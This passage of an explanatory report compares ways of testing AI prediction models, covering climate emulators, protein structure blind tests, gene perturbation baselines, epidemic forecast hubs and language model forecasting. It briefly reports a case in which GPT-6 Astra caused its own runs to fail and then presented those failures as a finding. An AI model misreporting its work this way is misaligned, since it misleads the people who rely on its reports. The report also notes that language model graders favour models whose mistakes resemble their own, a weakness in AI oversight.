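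| Thousands of simulated years to estimate rare events in today's climate | Frequency of extremes in held-out years and in long physics-based simulations; stability | Extremes too rare or too common for the planner's purpose, or a climate that drifts | Useful for exploration, but not yet for setting safety standards |
| Projections for a world 2 K warmer than today | Separate changes to the ocean and carbon dioxide; energy balance; training on a simulated present and testing on a simulated future | Cooling land, a planet that gains energy as it warms, or another response that contradicts well-established theory | Models trained only on the historical record are inadequate |

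Forecasters can test a model's ten-day temperature forecasts directly and will notice a fault within days, so wrongly trusting the model does fairly little harm. For this use, it doesn't matter that AI models lack a butterfly effect or may respond wrongly to carbon dioxide. The exact purpose still matters, because a smoothed forecast may give the best single estimate of next week's temperature but a poor estimate of the chance of frost. Warnings of record heat need a separate test, and the evidence that probabilistic AI models do better on record heat comes from a single year.

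**Rare events in today's climate.** An event that happens once a century may be missing from 40 years of observations. In 10,000 simulated years it would occur about 100 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 10%. ACE2 could simulate that many years in a week on one graphics processor.

The extra years reduce only the sampling error. Most of the AIMIP models make day-to-day variations 2–10% too small. If daily temperature follows a normal distribution, a 5% shortfall makes days more than three standard deviations above average 41% rarer, and a 10% shortfall makes them 68% rarer. A model could therefore simulate the average climate very well and still lead a city to prepare for far too few dangerous days.

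The evidence on extreme rainfall is mixed for AI models trained on physics-based simulations. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, 2026) presents an AI model of the atmosphere and ocean that runs about 40 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates. It closely reproduces the long-term climate, including El Niño, but is less accurate for the rarest and most extreme rainfall. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* reports that a version of ACE2 reproduced the extreme rainfall of a physics-based model run at 100-kilometre resolution more accurately than the same model did at 400 kilometres. That comparison used 50-year samples, so it is weaker evidence about once-in-a-thousand-year events.

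Engineers may not discover for decades that a flood defence is too low, so the standard for trusting AI models in this use should be strict. Until AI models meet such a standard, planners could use them to find plausible storms and then simulate those storms with a physics-based model.

The standard AIMIP models can't project a world 2 K warmer on their own, because they need ocean temperatures supplied and don't take greenhouse gases as an input. Even with a warmer ocean supplied, ACE2.1, MD-1.5 and cBottle cooled the land. These three models also fail Katzav's weaker standard, because scientists have good reason to rule out that result. NeuralGCM warmed the land more than the ocean, but this one success does not establish that its rainfall, clouds or stability can be trusted.

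The version of ACE2 trained with randomly varying carbon dioxide is better suited to a narrower purpose, exploring SHiELD's behaviour with less computing. It closely reproduces how SHiELD responds to a warmer ocean, so researchers could use it this way once they have investigated the abrupt climate shift in one of the emulator's long runs. Its results would not be independent evidence about the real climate.

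### What weather services have done

Weather services have so far mostly added AI models to their physics-based ones instead of replacing them. ECMWF runs both kinds of ensemble. NOAA put its global AI model, AIGFS, into operation in December 2025, according to Lee (2026) in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, a Korean review of AI forecasting. AIGFS makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of GFS, NOAA's physics-based model. Lee describes a division of labour in which AI models forecast ordinary weather and storm tracks using little computing power.

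A forecasting service that already runs a physics-based model can add an AI model at almost no extra cost. Forecasters can then compare the two every day and rely on the physics-based model if the AI model fails.

Removing the physics-based model would save far more money, but most AI models start from an analysis that a physics-based model helps to make. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an exception, AI-DOP, which makes forecasts directly from observations and which the centre began bringing into real time in November. But *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* notes that even such systems use observational products that involve physical modelling. If physics-based modelling deteriorated, so would AI models' training data and the benchmarks used to judge them.

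### What climate modellers say about projections

Tom Beucler and twelve colleagues, who wrote that review in October 2026, include developers of ACE2 and of CliMA, a hybrid climate model. They consider it infeasible to learn the climate's response to new forcing from observations alone, and propose two minimum requirements for AI climate models:

- Users must be able to change each forcing, such as greenhouse gases, airborne particles or land use, independently of the others.
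- Developers must test the model outside its training conditions, including on extremes and on climates that never occurred.

The standard AIMIP models fail the first requirement by design. That failure would matter especially for geoengineering, which might cool the planet while carbon dioxide stayed high. Clouds respond to both temperature and carbon dioxide, and the historical record does not separate the two effects.

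Physics-based projections are uncertain, since CMIP6 models disagree widely about climate sensitivity. Beucler and colleagues want developers to combine learned and physics-based parts, and to decide which parts to learn based on the conditions the data cover. In CliMA's snow model, for example, a network learns how snow behaves from current observations, while fixed equations conserve water and energy. The network can learn from current observations because today's snow plausibly already spans the conditions of a warmer world, as it is found from low valleys to high mountains and from mild regions to the Arctic.

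AI may be useful for adding local detail to physics-based projections, but in one set of tests, AI models trained only on historical conditions could underestimate future changes. Adding warmer climates to their training improved the results.

Beucler and colleagues expect many specialised models rather than one that suits every purpose. They recommend that each model come with a description of its training data, training objective, skill, uncertainty and computing requirements, and ideally the conditions in which it is valid. A flood planner who had not helped build a model could then at least check whether anyone had tested it for floods.

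## Applying the tests to protein, cell and epidemic prediction

Researchers who predict protein structures, cell behaviour and epidemics face many of the same problems as climate scientists, including leakage, weak baselines and conditions outside the training data. But they can check predictions against new outcomes within weeks or months. Researchers in each field are especially good at a different kind of test. Structural biologists run blind tests and measure how accuracy falls on unfamiliar cases, cell biologists compare AI models with very simple baselines, and epidemiologists compare and combine forecasts in real time.

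### Blind tests of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Measuring the shape can take months of laboratory work, so researchers try to compute it from the amino acid sequence. Every two years since 1994, they have tested their methods in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). According to CASP (2026), laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure provide its sequence, and groups submit predictions before the structure is public. Independent assessors, who can't compete in the part they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental result.

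The usual score for a single protein is:

GDT_TS = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) / 4

*P*<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured position after a program lines up the predicted and measured structures. *P*<sub>2</sub>, *P*<sub>4</sub> and *P*<sub>8</sub> are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. An ångström is roughly the width of a small atom. In 2020, when Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold2, the median score of the best prediction for each target rose above 90 out of 100.

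Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, summarise the 2024 round, CASP16, in which 110 groups made predictions for 101 targets:

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Probably as close to experiments as experimental error allows |
| Complexes of several proteins | Contact score of about 0.8 out of 1, but poor results for three of eight antibody-type targets |
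| RNA | Deep learning no better than traditional methods, and both poor without a similar known structure |
| Position of a drug-like molecule in a protein | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold3, accurate enough for chemists in about half of cases |
| Strength of a drug's binding | Rank correlation with measurements of only 0.42 |

The organisers ran a second round of binding-strength predictions in which they gave participants the experimental structures. The predictions did not improve, so errors in the predicted structures were not the main problem. WP-MIP's organisers take the same approach by giving every weather model ECMWF's starting data.

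CASP also tests whether a method can identify its own good predictions. Groups had to choose the most accurate of about 8,040 computed structures for each target. AlphaFold2's confidence estimates were better at this than other groups' methods.

The organisers of CASP17, the 2026 round, chose tasks that deep learning still does badly, including predicting the structures of antibody complexes, RNA and proteins that change shape. They announced the results in Rome at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best candidate structure. Coming first does not show that the antibody problem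 is solved, because the best of many poor predictions would also come first. In 2024, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of complexes were very difficult, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly.

### How accuracy falls for unfamiliar drugs

A blind test prevents leakage, but its targets may still resemble the training data. Most of CASP16's drug targets were well-known proteins, and similar molecules were already in the public database. Only one involved a search for a new class of drug.

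Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much this familiarity helps. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* describes its test set of 2,073 protein–drug structures, all released after the training data cutoff of 30 September 2021. The researchers scored each structure from 0 to 100 for similarity to the training data and divided the set into eight groups. IPT's trade journal article *Co-Folding Models* reports that accuracy fell almost linearly as similarity decreased, to about 20% for the most novel drug positions.

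An average over the whole set would largely hide this, because the least similar group contains only 76 structures, or 4% of the total, while 71% of the structures have a similarity above 50. The group's small size also makes the result for novel drugs imprecise. With 76 independent cases and a success rate of 20%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

The decline could mean that the models memorise, but unfamiliar structures may also be harder for any method. Comparing AI models with docking programs, which search for a position where a drug fits, can help separate the two explanations. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that AI models generally beat docking, although AlphaFold 3 still had trouble with novel positions. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three AI models on compounds missing from their training data.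 The models could place a drug correctly even when they got the protein's shape wrong, and they missed rare changes in that shape. Docking was better than the models at picking out promising drugs from a large collection.

Matthew Masters and colleagues tested the models' physics more directly in 2025. They altered proteins so that bulky amino acids filled the pocket where the drug normally binds. The AI models still placed the drug there with high confidence, although it could no longer fit. Like the ACE2 experiment that held carbon dioxide constant, this test changes one input, and scientists know roughly what should happen as a result.

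Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, announces 717 new structures for testing, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the OpenBind project aims to produce 500,000 in five years. Training on the extra structures should improve the models, but evaluators will have to hold back some unfamiliar ones for testing.

### Simple baselines for gene experiments

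Biologists can switch genes in a cell on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't test every combination, so developers have built AI models to predict the results, some pretrained on data from millions of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five pretrained models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple alternatives.

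One test used data on 100 genes activated singly and 124 pairs activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One baseline always predicted no change. Another added the separate effects of genes A and B, on a logarithmic scale:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

The additive baseline isn't trained on any gene pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error. By definition, the additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. None of the deep-learning models predicted interactions better than the baseline that predicted no change, although a complex model ought to be useful for this task.

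The researchers also tested how well models predicted the effects of single genes missing from the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response to the genes in the training data. The most reliable method was a linear model that used data from similar experiments on another type of cell. *Systema* likewise found that simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets.

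*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argues that common scores are at fault because they reward a model for predicting the average. For example, suppose switching off a gene changes 20 of 1,000 other genes by 2 units each. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20 × 4 = 80. A model that correctly predicts 12 of the 20 changes, but has random errors of 0.3 units in every gene, gets 8 × 4 + 1,000 × 0.09 = 122. It scores worse even though it found most of the affected genes. For a similar reason, AI weather models can lower their squared error by blurring storms.

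In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues attribute the poor results largely to the scoring metrics. The metrics cannot be the whole explanation for gene pairs, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they scored only the most strongly affected genes.

Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, offer a partial reconciliation. They work for GenBio AI, a company that develops such models, and tested more than 600 models. On the gene-pair dataset, they too saw little benefit from pretrained models. Larger datasets, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types, showed clear differences. The researchers compared each model with both a simple average and the estimated error of the experiment itself:

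share of gap closed = (error of average − error of model) / (error of average − experimental error)

In one cell type, the best approach closed 77% of the gap. It combined a pretrained representation of known protein interactions with a simple method that averages the results for similar genes. More elaborate prediction methods did no better. Some pretrained models therefore help, but the improvement depends more on the information they contain than on how complex the prediction method is.

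Public competitions have exposed further problems with scoring. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, asked teams to predict the effects of suppressing genes in human stem cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The leaderboard did not penalise teams for falling below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores, one of which they could improve by exaggerating the predicted changes. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), a simple model dating from 1970 led for a while and finished 15th.

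Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder version with six scores, six new cell types and no training set. The gene-sequencing company Illumina (2026) announced that it had won. According to the headline of DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. The rules allowed teams to use their own data, but a team that can measure something close to the answer has less need to predict it. To test prediction alone, organisers have to choose outcomes that participants cannot measure before the deadline.

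### Epidemic forecast hubs

Epidemiologists have no such problem, because nobody can measure next month's hospital admissions today. In a forecast hub, many teams submit forecasts every week for the same places and dates, in the same format. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub started in April 2020. Teams gave a range of probabilities, and the hub's researchers scored them mainly with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS used for weather ensembles. It averages the error of the median forecast with scores for several intervals:

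interval score = width of interval + (2/α) × distance of outcome outside interval

Here α is the probability the forecaster gives to outcomes outside the interval, and lower scores are better. If an 80% interval runs from 100 to 200 deaths and 230 people die, the score is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. An interval from 80 to 240 would have scored 160. A forecaster therefore gains from narrow intervals only when they usually contain the outcome.

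For most of its history, the hub combined the teams' forecasts by taking the median. If five teams predict 90, 100, 110, 120 and 1,000 deaths, the median is 110 while the mean is 284, so one badly wrong model has little effect on the median. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate from April 2020 to October 2021. About two thirds of the 27 individual models in the study beat a baseline that held deaths at the latest weekly level.

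The combined forecast does not always rank first. Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues (2024) evaluated forecasts of hospital admissions in FluSight, the influenza hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The combination came second in the 2021–22 season and fifth in 2022–23. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The combination is still a sensible choice for a health department that can't know in advance which model will do best.

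*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Velma Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. All the forecasts were least reliable when trends changed quickly, which is when hospitals most need a warning. As cases rose in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half of them.

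The forecaster's dilemma explains some of this, because selecting periods of growth also selects outcomes that were higher than expected. But if growth took up a fifth of the weeks and a forecast's 95% intervals had the right coverage overall, they would still contain 75% of the outcomes during growth even if every miss fell in those weeks. The forecasts were therefore probably overconfident as well. Combining the forecasts could not fix this when most teams missed the same turning point.

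### What climate scientists and these fields could learn from each other

The most useful feature of these tests is a steady supply of new outcomes, which climate scientists can't get. CASP's assessors get dozens of new structures every two years, and a forecast hub gets new data every week. Cell biologists can also change one gene at a time in real cells, whereas Clark and colleagues had to use a physics-based model to vary carbon dioxide independently of ocean temperature.

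Climate scientists could still copy how these researchers report their results. They could follow Cole and colleagues' comparison and report an AI climate model's error alongside a simple baseline and the best score that internal variability allows. They could also plot accuracy against distance from the training data, as the Runs N' Poses benchmark does. To do this, they would train models on one simulated climate and test them on progressively warmer ones.

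Having many outcomes can also give false confidence. The 9.7 million COVID-19 forecasts covered only a few major waves, so they provide little independent evidence about turning points. Epidemiologists and biologists could supplement their scores with experiments like AIMIP's warmer ocean, in which every group makes the same artificial change. For example, epidemic modellers could all simulate a sudden fall in social contact, and protein modellers could all try to place a drug in a blocked pocket.

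Epidemiologists have already adopted the climate scientists' practice of separating scenarios from forecasts. Since December 2020, teams in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub have projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under shared assumptions about vaccination, new variants and other factors. Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) found that these assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant arrived. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was consistently more reliable than any single model's. Hausfather and colleagues separated scenarios from forecasts in a similar way for old climate projections, but those outcomes took decades to arrive.

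## Applying the tests to language models and other general AI systems

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and companies build products such as ChatGPT and Claude on such networks. People use the same model to write software, summarise contracts and forecast elections, so evaluators can't list every condition in which people will use it. Even so, researchers have tried counterparts of most of the climate scientists' procedures:

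| Procedure | Counterpart for general AI systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hindcasts | Forecasts of world events with known outcomes | Tried, but information often leaks |
| Real-time forecasts | Live sets of forecasting questions | Tried |
| Common protocol | Joint tests by government AI institutes | Tried on a small scale |
| Checks for shared errors | Comparing the wrong answers of many models | Tried |
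| Out-of-distribution tests | Tasks that appeared after training | Tried in narrow cases |
| Physical consistency | Rules of probability | Tried for forecasts only |
| Adequacy for purpose | Grading models on an organisation's own work | Tried at a few workplaces |
| Combining models | Teams of forecasting bots | Tried |
| Combining models | Ensembles of AI risk models | Only proposed |

Language models that forecast world events are the closest match to weather and climate models, because evaluators can eventually score an election forecast against the outcome, as they can a hurricane forecast.

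### How answers leak into tests on past events

A typical question is whether another country will join NATO by a certain date. The model gives a probability, and evaluators usually calculate the Brier score, the squared error of that probability. To avoid waiting months for the outcome, they often use questions that already have answers and tell the model to forecast from an earlier date. This is a hindcast, which machine-learning researchers call a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can reach the model.

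The model may have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's answers become unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the model was trained on nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It may have guessed, because newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit.

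A model that searches the web can find pages written after the event it is asked to forecast. Even if every page is old, the search engine's ranking reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

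The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 uses only questions that already have answers, including one from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if she had died. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for a similar reason. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can also give away the answer, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which few people would think to ask unless it had happened. In that dataset, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

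Finally, a model may copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from public forecasting sites, where people may have discussed them for years. A model that matches the human average may simply have found it. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving models the human forecast and measuring how much they improve on it.

### An audit of search filters

Many researchers have relied on a search engine's date filter to keep later information out of a backtest. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 393 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The researchers used Google to retrieve about 100 pages for each question, all supposedly from before the question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

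A third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had major leakage, meaning it allowed a strong inference about the answer, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The rates per question are high partly because each search returns so many pages. If each page had an independent 1% chance of giving the answer, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 pages gave it.

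Some pages had changed since they first appeared. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2017 database that its editors had kept updating until 2023, and a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages gave the wrong date for their last update. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about war by 2024.

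El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and chose only questions for which a page gave the answer:

| Pages the model received | Average Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Only pages with major leakage or the answer | 0.108 | 0.014 |

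Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. With clean pages, the model's average score was only slightly better than that, so the pages gave it almost no help. Its median score was low because it did fairly well on most questions, but some confident mistakes raised the average. With leaked pages, the same model appeared to be a skilled forecaster.

The experiment probably overstates how much leaks would affect an ordinary backtest, where only some questions have a page with the answer and that page appears among clean ones. If leaks improved the score by the same amount but only on 41% of questions, the average would improve by about 0.055 instead of 0.134. The ratings are also imperfect. The same language model rated the pages and made the forecasts, and its ratings exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

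### Closing the leaks

Some researchers add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter and a second language model that checks the text for information from after the cutoff. It also limits the dates that other tools can return and blocks websites that publish the answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks the evidence in the model's response, flags anything that may come from after the cutoff, and has the model forecast again without it. Such filters can miss a leak, and the model that checks for leaks may make the same mistakes as the forecaster.

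A frozen archive is more secure because nobody can update its pages. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, a model could read only what people had written before a chosen date. The questions came from 216 markets on Polymarket, where people bet on events, so evaluators can also compare a forecast with the market price on the same date.

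Ye and colleagues tested nine older models whose weights anyone can download. Only three scored better than 0.25 without the archive. Eight improved when given access to it, and the best model's score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. This 0.055 gain is the same size as the rough estimate of what leaks might add to an ordinary backtest, so an evaluator who relied on a date filter could easily mistake a leak for a real benefit of searching.

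The archive helped most with sport and awards, which people on Reddit discuss in factual detail. It made entertainment forecasts worse. Most of those questions were about whether a song would reach number one, and the answer was nearly always no, but the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence for yes.

These gains may be overstated, because Ye and colleagues used the known outcomes when they selected markets with good coverage on Reddit. The selection could favour events where the archive pointed to the right answer. The archive also restricts only what a model can look up. All nine models were released before the test period, but a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training.

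Researchers can keep later knowledge out of a model by training it from scratch only on text from before a fixed date. AIMIP's organisers similarly restricted training to 1979–2014. Ye and colleagues cite two projects that train models this way, one of which produced Talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff. But this method can't remove later knowledge from an existing commercial model.

Evaluators can still look for signs of memorisation. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model with a control model whose own cutoff doesn't fall near the date in question:

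jump = (model's lead over control before the date) − (model's lead over control after it)

The subtraction matters because older questions may be easier. Memorisation should produce a jump at the model's own cutoff and at no other date, much as cBottle's match with the observed stratospheric winds vanished when its test period began. None of the four leading models tested showed a significant jump. The test could detect only large effects, so smaller leaks remain possible.

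### Current scores on live questions

Questions about the future avoid all these leaks except the copying of human forecasts. Metaculus runs a regular tournament, FutureEval, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of ten professionals. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

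| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the bots could actually be roughly 6 points ahead of the professionals or behind them. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but one season is too short to show that they equal the professionals. Professionals also took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

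ForecastBench, another live test, gave a similar result. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on it. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

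In a live test, one event can decide many questions, a weakness the COVID-19 forecasts shared. Suppose every answer depends on an election that either side is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% throughout scores 0.25. One who answers as if one side were certain to win is equally likely to score a perfect 0 or a 1, for an average of 0.5. With many entrants, the winner will probably be a forecaster who took this gamble and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates.

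They also point out that an average Brier score is a poor measure of skill on rare events. On a set of 50 questions with a 50% chance of a yes and 50 with a 5% chance, a forecaster who answers the rare-event questions perfectly but has no skill on the others scores 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but cuts the error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) score of 0.099. An evaluator who cares about pandemics or wars should therefore score rare events separately, for the same reason that meteorologists score record heat separately.

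### Common protocols

Government institutes that test AI models have run joint exercises that resemble a small intercomparison project. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced its first, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it invented facts not in a supplied text. They found that small differences in method, and in how engineers had optimised the model to run efficiently, could affect the results.

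In 2025 the network tested two models in ten languages. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. A language model's reliability as a grader, compared with human reviewers, also varied by both. A third exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Its organisers focused on problems with the test methods instead of ranking the models.

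These exercises resemble AIMIP, but in AIMIP many groups run the same experiment on different models, while the institutes had many teams test the same few models. Comparing the teams' results shows how much a score depends on who runs the test.

The test set-up can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the developer's systems (EconoTimes, 2026). Publishing both scores serves much the same purpose as WP-MIP's two streams of forecasts, one from shared starting data and one from each centre's own. The standard score is better for comparing models, while the adapted score gives a better idea of what a well-equipped user could achieve, so a leaderboard that mixed the two would be misleading.

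### Shared errors between language models

Most language models learn from similar text, just as most AI weather models learn from ERA5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

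Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, which suggests shared causes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

Consulting more models helps less when they share errors. If three models are each right 80% of the time, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. As with climate models, the effective number of models can be much smaller than the number compared.

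The problem also affects grading, because many evaluators use one language model to grade another's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were growing more similar as their capabilities improved. Using a grader from another company is therefore sensible but doesn't guarantee an independent check.

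### Unfamiliar tasks and the rules of probability

Evaluators seldom know everything in a language model's training data, but they can use tasks created after its training. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a test by Epoch AI, a research organisation. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game released nearly a decade ago. Players have written a great deal about the game, so the model could have learned tactics from their advice.

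The researchers therefore also tested the model on the sequel, which came out in 2026. The model won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest level, which is easier than the original's. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so relative to them, the model did better in the unfamiliar game. Its results on the original therefore don't seem to come only from prior knowledge. But the two games are similar, so success in the sequel is weak evidence of how the model would do on an entirely new kind of task.

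Evaluators can also check whether forecasts are consistent with each other. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1, and two events together can't be more likely than either alone. Evaluators can use these rules, like conservation laws, to find some errors without outcome data. Paleka and colleagues report that language models are not very consistent. But a consistent forecaster can still be useless. For example, a forecaster that gives every event and its opposite a 50% probability passes the first check.

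### Benchmark scores and real work

Parker asks whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. Epoch AI asked the same question about six AI models in its November 2026 test, where the purpose was to do Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met that standard. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

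In an earlier version of the test, from October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that such a score means the output met 65% of the requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all such work from a person. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of its runs could not produce an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

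These results come from a small sample. The October version had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning, and each model attempted each task once. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, so a hospital or law firm would need its own test.

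A single index can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index when it took the lead, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company choosing a programming assistant by the overall ranking alone would have chosen the wrong model.

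Epoch has already used its test to decide what to automate. Claude Fable 5.1 produced acceptable basic charts on the first attempt most of the time, so the researchers removed that task from the test and now partly automate it. This illustrates adequacy for purpose, since the same model remained unsuitable for designing more complicated graphics.

### Combining forecasts and risk models

When Metaculus combined bots' forecasts in the summer tournament, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Combinations of 30 or more bots did worse than the best ten. Giving every bot a vote worked poorly here because the many weak bots outweighed the good ones.

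Other researchers want to combine models of the risks that AI poses to society. These risk models are not AI models. They break a possible disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, into steps and estimate how likely each step is. A simple version calculates:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm from each success

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models instead of one. It suggests that an ensemble of models with different structures and assumptions may be the most defensible approach, and cites climate science and epidemiology as precedents. Agreement among the models should increase confidence, while differences show which assumptions matter most.

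One such assumption is that the steps of an attack are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a single skill determines all five, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If every risk model in an ensemble made this assumption, their forecasts could agree closely and still be badly wrong.

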